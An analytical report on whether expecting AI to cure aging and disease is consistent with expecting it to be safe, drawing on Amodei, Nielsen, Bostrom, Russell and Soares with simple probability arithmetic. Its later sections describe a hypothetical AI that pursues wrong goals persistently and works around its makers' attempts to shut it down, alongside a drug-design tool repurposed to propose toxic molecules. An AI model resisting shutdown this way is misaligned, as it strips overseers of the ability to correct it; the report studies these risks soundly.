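# Whether expecting AI to cure aging and disease is consistent with expecting it to be safe

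## The two expectations and what would make them conflict

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to transform medicine. The most optimistic think that within a decade or two it will cure or prevent most disease, including much of what kills people in old age, and slow aging itself. Some who share this hope also expect AI to pose little danger. Critics argue that an AI able to defeat cancer and aging could also do enormous harm, so anyone who expects the cures has to take the harm seriously too.

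In this report, *the cures* means AI curing aging and disease. *Catastrophe* means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether AI causes it by itself or people cause it by using AI. *The charge* is that one cannot consistently expect AI to cure aging and disease and also expect it to be safe. This is narrower than a claim that AI is dangerous, because someone's expectations could be consistent even if they were badly wrong about how safe AI is, or inconsistent even if they turned out, by luck, to be right about safety.

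### The hope

The most detailed statement of the hope is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI could bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that people working without it would make in 50 to 100. He expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious disease, perhaps 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, and cures for most genetic disease. He calls these guesses and thinks many details will prove wrong.

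In a passage that appears in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". The trend alone is weak support because, as he says, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing the deaths of children, and slowing aging is a different problem. He repeated the idea at Davos in January 2025, saying that the doubling could come in 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

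Those years begin only once *powerful AI* exists, which Amodei defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and engineering. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including the internet. Given a task that takes days or weeks, it works independently, as a good employee would, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train the model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

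Amodei argues that medicine needs AI this strong because analyzing other people's data is the smaller part of biology. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or humans to run them, and invents new methods of measurement. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks there aren't more mainly because of a lack of insight. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used to edit genes. He argues that with far more talent at work, such discoveries could come ten times as often.

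He also says that experiments would slow the work. Cells can only grow so fast, animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years, so he doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in a single year. He does not think the trials rule out getting it in a decade, because much of their length comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months.

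Two years after the essay, the cures are still a forecast. In an August 15, 2026 post on X, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Amodei wrote that the promise to cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people think it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he conceded AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises. He still stands by the prediction, and The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that he hopes for early signs within months and "incredible results in the coming years".

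### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, presents a thought experiment in *ASI existential risk* (2025). A doomsday cultist asks a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, to design a deadly airborne virus. Nielsen grants that people who think AI will never be very capable can dismiss this scenario. But people who expect AI to resemble a team of brilliant scientific advisers must "rely on guardrails built into the system, not any fundamental lack of capability". His underlying point is that deep knowledge of nature is dual use, meaning that it can be used to help or to harm.

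In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related complaint about colleagues who answered talk of danger by denying that superhuman AI was possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he found this a strange way to defend a field whose long-term goal is to build such machines. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He added that without the prospect of benefits, nobody would be pushing the research along and the danger would never arise.

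Nielsen and Russell both criticize people who feel safe because they expect AI to be weak, yet feel hopeful because they expect it to be strong. Named examples of such people are hard to find. Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who both answered worries about risk by pointing to medicine. But they meant better diagnosis and fewer medical errors, which fall far short of curing aging. Russell also quotes Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's claim that the danger is remote would conflict with a forecast of imminent cures, but Russell does not show Ng making such a forecast.

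Most of the famous people who predict that AI will cure aging and disease also take its dangers seriously, including Amodei and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Time quoted Kurzweil on "a moral imperative to realize this promise while controlling the peril". Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, comes closer to the critics' description. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he conceded that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but insisted that it is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. His confidence does not rest on AI being weak, however, so the simplest form of the critics' charge does not apply to him either.

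Better evidence that people hold both expectations comes from the longevity movement. Alex P, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum after spending time in anti-aging circles, reported that people there are "very hyped about AI coming and curing aging" and dismiss safety concerns, and called this outlook exceedingly common. This is one person's impression, but it makes it likely that many people hold both beliefs. It doesn't show why they think AI is safe, and whether they contradict themselves depends on their reasons.

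### Capability, disposition and threshold

*Capability* is what an AI system can do if it tries or if someone asks. *Disposition* is what it tends to do with its capabilities. A surgeon has the skill to kill a patient with one cut, but patients accept surgery because they trust the surgeon not to. Much of the appeal of the charge of inconsistency comes from confusing capability with disposition. The claim that AI could kill us is only about capability, so it takes a further premise about disposition to conclude that AI is not safe.

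People who argue that AI is dangerous generally treat its capabilities and its goals as separate premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the claim that AI systems will be highly capable as a separate step from the claim that some of them will pursue goals consistently over long periods. Russell also separates capabilities from goals when he cites the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew from David Hume and which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. In Russell's example, a self-driving car that gets better at driving does not begin to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

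The thesis helps the optimist less than it seems to, because it implies that intelligence brings neither bad goals nor good ones. Russell thinks the position is worse than neutral, because a machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from reaching that objective. An optimist who relies on good dispositions therefore needs grounds for some confidence in *alignment*, the work of making an AI system's dispositions match what its makers or users intend. Even an AI aligned with its users could do harm if their intentions are bad, as with Nielsen's cultist, who wants an obedient machine.

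A *threshold* is the level of capability at which a given result becomes possible. Amodei uses the word for the point from which he counts his 5 to 10 years. The cures and catastrophe each have a threshold, and nothing in the definitions makes the two equal.

### A test for consistency

Probabilities make it possible to say exactly when the two beliefs collide. Let B be the cures, D catastrophe, and C the arrival of AI strong enough for the cures, all within the same period, say the next 30 years. Suppose an optimist gives the cures an 80% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance:

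P(B) = 0.8 and P(D) = 0.05.

These two numbers are consistent. Even if B and D could never both happen, their probabilities add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 for futures with neither.

C is what ties them together. AI cannot deliver the cures unless AI strong enough to deliver them exists, so every future that contains B also contains C, and C must be at least as probable as B:

P(C) ≥ P(B) = 0.8.

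Now write P(D|C) for the probability of catastrophe given that such AI arrives. The chance that the AI arrives and catastrophe happens is P(C) × P(D|C), and this cannot be larger than the total chance of catastrophe. So:

P(D|C) ≤ P(D) / P(C) ≤ 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.0625.

The optimist is committed to a chance of catastrophe of about 6% at most, given AI strong enough for the cures, and needs a reason to think such AI is that safe. Raising the probability of C doesn't help, because the limit would drop to 5% if such AI were certain to arrive.

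This is a demanding commitment but not an absurd one, and arithmetic alone can't support a stronger charge. Whether 94% is reasonable depends on whether AI that strong would have goals of its own, who would get to use it, and how well its makers could control it.

Russell, one of the critics, holds that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. If he is right, and catastrophe would always prevent the cures, then B and D exclude each other, and anyone who gives the cures an 80% chance can give catastrophe no more than 20%. High confidence in the cures would then imply a fairly low estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which is nearly the reverse of the critics' charge. But citing the 80% as evidence of safety would be circular, because whoever gives that figure has already assumed that the world will probably avoid catastrophe. The implication also fails if the cures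 could come first and the catastrophe later.

### Where the contradiction is

The optimist's estimates contradict each other if the 5% chance of catastrophe rests on a particular reason. Suppose the optimist thinks catastrophe is unlikely because AI as strong as people fear will probably never exist, and gives it perhaps a 10% chance of arriving. Suppose also that the cures would need roughly that same AI. Its unlikely arrival would keep the risk low, but it would also cap the chance of the cures, P(B), at the chance of such AI, P(C) = 0.1. The optimist has put P(B) at 0.8, so one of these two estimates has to change.

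People can make the same mistake about dates. If AI of that strength is a century away, and so not worth worrying about, then the cures that depend on it are a century away too. Someone could expect the cures soon and the danger much later, and not notice the conflict for years if the two subjects never came up together.

So an optimist's stated reason for feeling safe matters more than the numbers do. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) offer a useful way to sort such reasons in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one premise to fail. In two of the stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful, because science hits a barrier (*technical plateau*) or because humanity bans the research (*cultural plateau*).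 In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful, but humanity survives because the systems' goals keep them from destroying it (*alignment*) or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (*oversight*).

An optimist about the cures can consistently tell the alignment story or the oversight story, because both allow the AI to arrive and offer a reason for P(D|C) to be low. The plateau stories are harder to use, because a plateau that stops AI before it becomes dangerous may also stop it before it produces the cures, and the optimist is then back to the 10%.

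"May" is the important word there. A plateau could also fall in between.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that the cures need less capability than catastrophe does. Let the chance of AI reaching the cure threshold be 80%, and the chance of its going on to reach the danger threshold 20%. Suppose also that catastrophe has a 25% chance once AI is past the danger threshold and no chance below it. Then:

P(D) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

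P(B) can be 0.8 only if AI that reaches the cure threshold always delivers the cures. This assumption is generous, but any coherent example with a high P(B) needs a similar one. It restores the optimist's original figures, which rest partly on the claim that very strong AI probably won't arrive. That claim led to a contradiction earlier, but it doesn't here because "very strong" now means stronger than the cures require.

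The figures are also within the ceiling. Of the futures in which AI reaches the cure threshold, one in four goes on to reach the danger threshold, and a quarter of those end in catastrophe. That makes about 6% (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), which is what the test allowed. But most of the other 94% now comes from AI stopping before the danger threshold. If AI passes that threshold, this optimist expects catastrophe one time in four, and few people would call that believing AI is safe.

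The chance of catastrophe now depends on which threshold is lower. If AI instead becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough for the cures, the 80% of futures that reach the cure threshold have all passed the danger threshold first. With the same 25% chance of catastrophe past the danger threshold, the overall chance is at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, four times the optimist's figure. The result is the same if the two thresholds coincide.

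The gap between the two thresholds also has to last. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, and AI companies would presumably keep improving their systems during clinical trials. An optimist who relies on two thresholds has to explain why AI would reach the lower one and then stay below the higher one until the cures are ready, and for the rest of the 30 years if the 5% is a forecast for that period. A technical barrier or a ban might keep AI below the higher threshold, but without some such reason, the 20% depends on hoping that the timing works out.

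Amodei's definition of powerful AI makes the gap between the cure threshold and the danger threshold look small. A system that runs for weeks unsupervised, uses the internet, orders materials and exists in millions of copies has most of the traits a critic would list in describing a dangerous one. By contrast, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already changed biology even though it can't do anything outside its task. Amodei calls it a "narrow tool in a narrow domain". If a collection of narrow tools could deliver the cures, the cure threshold would be far below the danger threshold, at least for the danger of AI escaping human control. People could still misuse the tools' results, so Nielsen's point about dual-use knowledge would still apply.

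### The four pairings

Cures and catastrophe can each be judged likely or unlikely, which gives four positions. The charge of inconsistency is aimed at optimists who expect cures without catastrophe. They may expect this because they trust AI's dispositions, as Andreessen does, because they trust human oversight, or because they think curing disease requires much less capable AI than causing a catastrophe would. They contradict themselves only if they expect safety because they think AI won't become capable enough to produce the cures.

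*Neither* is the easiest pairing to hold consistently, because doubting that AI will ever be strong enough is a reason to expect neither cures nor catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to this position. He regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, though he thinks the pursuit of it does real harm. He calls OpenAI's experiments reckless for their role in the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Harm on that scale falls well short of catastrophe as defined here.

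People expect *catastrophe without cures* for two different reasons. Some doubt that superintelligence would produce the cures. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode with the physician Emilia Javorsky, presents the cure as a false promise used to justify a dangerous race. Others think a superintelligence could find the cures but expect it to kill everyone first. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that smarter-than-human AI could bring treatments for cancer and aging far sooner. They write that delaying it would lead to more deaths, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They want researchers to pursue the cures with ordinary biomedical science and narrow AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish people who don't believe that a rogue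 superintelligence would kill us from people who accept the danger and want to gamble anyway.

The remaining position is *a high chance of each*. If catastrophe would prevent the cures, both outcomes cannot be nearly certain, but someone could consistently give the cures a 60% chance and catastrophe 25%, which is a very high chance of mass death or lost control. Amodei holds this position, at least in outline. His 2024 essay opens by claiming that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He followed it in January 2026 with an essay warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in this second essay he expected AI as capable as humans within two years. The charge does not apply to this position, because anyone who holds it already accepts that the AI needed for the cures would be dangerous.

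## The view that knowledge able to cure is also able to kill

Nielsen's doomsday cultist comes from a longer argument that he has developed in several essays since 2024. The argument is more about knowledge than machines. He thinks that anyone who understands living things well enough to repair them also understands them well enough to do terrible damage.

### Nielsen's argument

People want powerful AI largely because it could discover how nature works, and medicines come from such discoveries. But Nielsen argues that a system good at finding helpful truths will also find closely related dangerous ones. He gives the example of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, which physicists developed in the early 20th century. It led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology and medicine, and helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had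 the benefits without the dangers.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of gene therapy. Doctors already treat spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, by using a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. To improve such treatments, researchers have to learn to control how viruses behave in the body, including how they get past the immune system. Someone who knows how to make a patient better can often use the same knowledge to do harm. The mathematician John von Neumann held much the same view. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes him as writing in 1955 that with technology "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

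If this is right, only people who expect AI to stay weak can count on it being unable to do harm. Everyone else has to rely on guardrails built into the AI systems or on outside institutions.

Nielsen doesn't expect the guardrails to hold. Nature is the same for everyone who studies it, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share, and armies and open-source developers will draw the line in different places from consumer companies. His 2026 essay gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute, a research organization, trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. The institute left out the viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the model handles such viruses very badly, as intended. But gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells, so even a well-intentioned company has a commercial reason to undo the omission.

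He therefore looks for safety outside the AI, and compares the problem to fire. Societies protect themselves from fire by using safer building materials, watching for fires and enforcing fire codes, not by trying to invent a match that won't burn down a house.

### A danger without a rogue AI

This danger requires only an AI that obeys someone like the cultist, not one that turns against people. The cultist has a real precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks did far less damage than they intended, and Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they usually lack. He also thinks that the attention given to rogue AI has misled people, because those who find that scenario implausible often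 dismiss the whole danger.

The general idea behind his argument is the vulnerable world hypothesis. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this in advance, so he thinks humanity was lucky.

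Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack or solve the most serious problems between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

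The few people who would commit mass murder matter more as destruction gets easier. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction and could not be deterred. If the rate is exactly one in a million and a weapon requires skills that 10,000 people have, the expected number of people both able and willing to use it is 0.01. If AI puts the same weapon within reach of 100 million people, the expected number is 100. These figures are right only if experts are as likely as anyone else to want to use the weapon, and many of the 100 would fail. Still, someone could worry about AI for this reason even while thinking that nearly everybody will use it well.

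Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

His hypothesis is about technology in general, and AI matters to it mainly because it could speed up discovery. If there is a black ball among the biological discoveries of the next century, the acceleration Amodei expects could bring it within a decade, along with the cures. This could happen even if every AI system refused every dangerous request, because people could still study and misuse the biology that AI had helped to discover.

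So an optimist who trusts AI's dispositions has answered only part of the objection. The optimist also has to think that developing the cures won't bring any such discovery within reach, or that people will manage to defend themselves against it.

### An experiment in drug design

The best-known evidence that cures and weapons can be closely related comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the organizers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how its methods could be misused. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing them. Their software normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. They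 had it look for toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, and many of the new ones had higher predicted toxicity than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina remarked on how much the process resembled the company's ordinary work.

Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not whether the molecules it proposed were toxic.

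Other experts doubted that the result brought a weapon much closer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that such software could still speed up the process. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons.

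Von Csefalvay's objection is good if the worry is catastrophe, because poisoners have always had plenty of poisons to choose from, and a poison doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The experiment is much better evidence that a tool for healing can be used to do harm with little effort. It also shows that this problem can begin before superintelligence, because the software was an ordinary drug-design tool with no goals of its own.

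Contagion makes the same overlap more serious. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article about reviewing biological AI models for risk, points out that a model able to design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more infectious.

### Whether the biology of aging is dangerous

Almost all of medicine is dual use in a weak sense, since nearly every drug is harmful at some dose, but this does not settle whether the knowledge needed to slow aging is dangerous. A catastrophe requires a way to harm enormous numbers of people who have not agreed to take anything. A treatment for aging would presumably affect only the people who receive it, and someone who learned from it how to make people age faster would still need a way to deliver the result to billions of people. Much of the biology of aging, such as how cells repair damage, has no obvious connection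 with contagion.

Other cures require knowledge closer to what an attacker would need. For example, researchers can hardly learn to stop infectious diseases without learning a lot about how they spread. Gene therapy is somewhere in between. If slowing aging requires changing genes throughout the body, researchers might have to become extremely good at getting viruses past human defenses. If it takes only pills, much less of what they learn would help anyone start an epidemic.

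"No obvious connection" is weak reassurance, though. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen recalls Castle Bravo, the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb. Its designers were among the best physicists in the world and had every reason to check their assumptions. They still expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

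Nielsen concedes, in a footnote to the same essay, that his dial is only a heuristic. It doesn't directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction rather than on turning an effect up or down. He says that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good or more harm is an empirical question about our universe. The quantum mechanics example therefore shows only that one deep theory led to both medicine and bombs. Other discoveries may be safer, and even the bomb depended on a scarce material that governments could guard.

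His argument is stronger if it is about the system that finds the cures rather than the cures. A human team that solved aging might learn very little about epidemics. But Amodei's virtual biologist could work on any problem in biology that a user chose, and if it were good enough to solve aging, it would probably be good at designing viruses too. The argument is much weaker if the cures come from a set of narrow tools, each limited to one part of the biology of aging.

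Bostrom suggests imagining that strings tie some of the balls in the urn together, so that drawing one pulls out others. Nobody knows how many of the cures are tied to a black ball, although tests of whether helpful and harmful capabilities rise together provide partial evidence.

### Whether defense gets the same help

Better biology also gives people better ways to protect themselves. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that defense could keep up with attack even in a world of very advanced AI. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and he was answering a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling people at once that they are infected, so that they can isolate, could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune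 defenses of the airways by another 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each patient with a disease would otherwise infect 15 people, these measures would reduce that to about 0.8 on average (15/18). An outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Buterin concludes that the measures would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them. An engineered virus might also spread more easily than measles. But clean air has a large advantage over a vaccine because it works against a virus nobody has seen before, so defenders don't have to guess what an attacker will choose.

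The order of discovery also matters. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen notes that the same pathogen might devastate one population and hardly affect another that already has immunity. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, or as soon afterwards as possible. He recommends slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring for outbreaks. He also warns that destruction may keep its advantage in some areas however far technology advances, in which case getting the order right would only delay the danger.

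Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build the defenses in time, even where they could. Commenting on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even COVID had not led to massive investment in fast defenses or to a halt in gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. Yudkowsky had not yet read Buterin's essay and did not address its estimates, but his comment bears on whether anyone will act on them. Cleaner indoor air does not require superintelligence, and a society that neglects it now might still neglect it after AI makes it cheaper.

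### Institutions and speed

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that humanity has always handled new technology by allowing it and then dealing with problems as they appear. This approach failed for a long time with leaded gasoline and asbestos, but he thinks that for every such failure there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, and they have kept nuclear weapons out of war since 1945. Nielsen also gives his critics a good thought experiment. Someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have predicted ruin and would not have foreseen the rule of law.

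Defenses against fire, developed over millennia, can work well but are expensive. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9% of its economy.

Nielsen answers that AI may not leave enough time to respond. He writes in *Which Future?* that without superintelligence he would have considerable faith in people's ability to respond to problems as they arise. But AI could discover new threats quickly, while many defenses require whole societies to coordinate through slower-moving institutions. Experts may also fail to see a threat coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

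Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed of defense. Suppose research turns up a serious new threat every 20 years, and society needs 5 years to build a defense against each. Over 30 years there will be 1.5 such threats on average. Adding up the time for which each one is open gives:

1.5 × 5 = 7.5 years of exposure.

If AI makes discovery ten times faster and defense no faster, there will be 15 threats in the same period:

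15 × 5 = 75 years of exposure.

If defense also becomes ten times faster:

15 × 0.5 = 7.5 years of exposure.

So an optimist can expect very fast discovery without expecting more danger, if defense speeds up by the same factor. The figure of 75 also overstates AI's long-run harm, because people would have discovered many of the same threats later without it. On the other hand, the model assumes that institutions facing 15 threats in 30 years would handle each as quickly as if it were the only one, and they probably wouldn't.

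Some institutions seem to be trying to keep up. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, published a report by a group of its scientific advisers. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI could help the organization anticipate new chemical threats, and that the same tools could let people design toxic chemicals faster and with less expertise. The group concluded that no single assessment could be enough because the field changes so quickly. It recommended, among other things, that the organization keep monitoring the technology and build its own ability to evaluate it. This preparation is useful, but it came four years after Urbina and Ekins published their warning.

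Scientists acted earlier in the case of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Some researchers had been working on basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. In 2024 many of them published a warning that such bacteria might escape immune defenses and spread unchecked, and they gave up the work before anyone had made any. Nielsen cites mirror bacteria as an example of a possible catastrophe, but the researchers' decision to stop is also evidence that people sometimes respond to a danger in advance.

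An optimist who expects the cures within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI is already counting on some institutions to speed up, because companies have to run trials and regulators have to approve the results. Regulators who can hurry a cancer drug can presumably hurry a vaccine too. But Nielsen's account of where safety comes from gives a reason to expect companies to supply cures more readily than protection against epidemics. He argues that companies supply safety readily when its absence hurts their own customers quickly and visibly, as in aviation, but supply too little when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Patients are waiting for a cancer cure and companies are eager to sell one, while protection against an epidemic that nobody has started yet has far fewer buyers. An optimist who relies on institutions therefore has to expect governments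 to pay for much of that protection in advance.

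## The view that long research projects require an AI that pursues goals

Nielsen's cultist needs an AI that obeys, whereas Nate Soares worries about AI that doesn't. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger. In 2023 he argued that an AI able to carry out long, difficult projects will tend to pursue goals stubbornly, and that these probably won't be the goals its makers had in mind. Curing aging looks like such a project. If Soares is right, capability and disposition are harder to separate in an AI than in a surgeon, because an AI skilled enough to find the cures would also tend to pursue goals stubbornly.

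### Persistence and wanting

Some people had noticed that chatbots didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the same chatbots were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

An AI trying to turn an idea about aging into a working treatment might receive a contaminated reagent, find that a promising compound kills the mice, and then learn that the protein the compound acts on matters less in people. After each setback, it has to work out what happened and find another way to the same treatment. If it switched to a new goal every time, it would never finish. So an AI that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same goal in circumstances nobody foresaw.

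Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Wanting comes in degrees, and Soares expects it to increase with skill at long tasks. He writes that an increase in this skill without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

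Persistence is not dangerous in itself. Patients benefit when a doctor keeps looking for a treatment after five have failed. The danger comes from a further claim, that an AI may end up with a different goal from the one its makers trained it to pursue. Soares's example is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but it produced people who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which at the time usually led to descendants. Birth control later let people satisfy these wants without having children. He expects training to leave an AI with a similar mix of goals that merely went along with success. He admits that he offers even less argument for this claim than for the one about persistence.

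If both claims are true, an AI that can cure aging is very good at overcoming obstacles to a goal nobody asked for. An attempt by its makers to shut it down is another obstacle, which the AI would try to get around as it did the contaminated reagent, even if it didn't hate anyone or fear death.

This is also Russell's reason for expecting machines to avoid being switched off. It is a case of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, including resources. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that instrumental convergence "is just planning", because planning means finding intermediate goals that help with a distant one. Companies are working hard to make AI better at that. Irving is unsure whether a model would choose to pursue a large disaster, but sees no natural point where the behavior would stop. Arepo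 (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that people have defined the idea too vaguely to get real predictions from it, and that its best version describes AI behavior poorly. This objection is strongest against sweeping claims about what any intelligent system must do. Soares needs only the narrower point that an AI can't finish a project after someone has switched it off. But whether it would resist depends on what else it wants. One reviewer of his essay noted that an AI, like many people, could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could be stronger.

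Soares and his colleagues make two separate claims in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals and that those goals will very likely be wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) disputes how much the second claim matters in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

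The claim about persistence therefore doesn't make the optimist's beliefs contradictory, but it does make them harder to hold. The optimist from the start of this report could allow a chance of catastrophe of at most about 6% given AI strong enough for the cures. Leave misuse aside, and suppose that catastrophe requires the AI to pursue goals persistently (W), the goals to be wrong (M) and people to fail to stop it (F), each given the ones before:

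P(D|C) = P(W) × P(M) × P(F) ≤ 0.0625.

Suppose the optimist thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI will have the wrong goals. If only one in five such AIs would pursue its goals persistently, P(F), the chance that people fail to stop an AI with the wrong goals, can be as high as 0.625. If Soares is right that all of them would, P(F) can be no more than 0.125, so people would have to stop such an AI at least seven times in eight.

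### An AI that only writes plans

An obvious alternative is an AI that never acts, which writers on AI safety call an *oracle*. People would ask it how to cure aging, read its plan, and carry it out themselves if they liked it. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, Soares argued that an oracle offers less protection than people think, because the full plan for a long project is too big to write down.

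Take a laboratory program of 20 experiments in which the choice of each one depends on the results so far. Suppose that each experiment can come out in 4 ways that call for different next steps. A complete plan has to name the next experiment for every possible series of results:

1 + 4 + 4² + ... + 4¹⁹ = (4²⁰ − 1) / 3 ≈ 367 billion experiments.

The laboratory will perform 20 of them.

A faster computer wouldn't remove the difficulty, because scientists often respond to a surprising result by rethinking the whole problem. A scientist only has to do this for results that occur, but an AI writing the plan in advance would also have to do it for billions that never do. Any plan short enough to read will therefore contain an instruction like "study the result and decide what to do next", which someone or something has to be able to follow.

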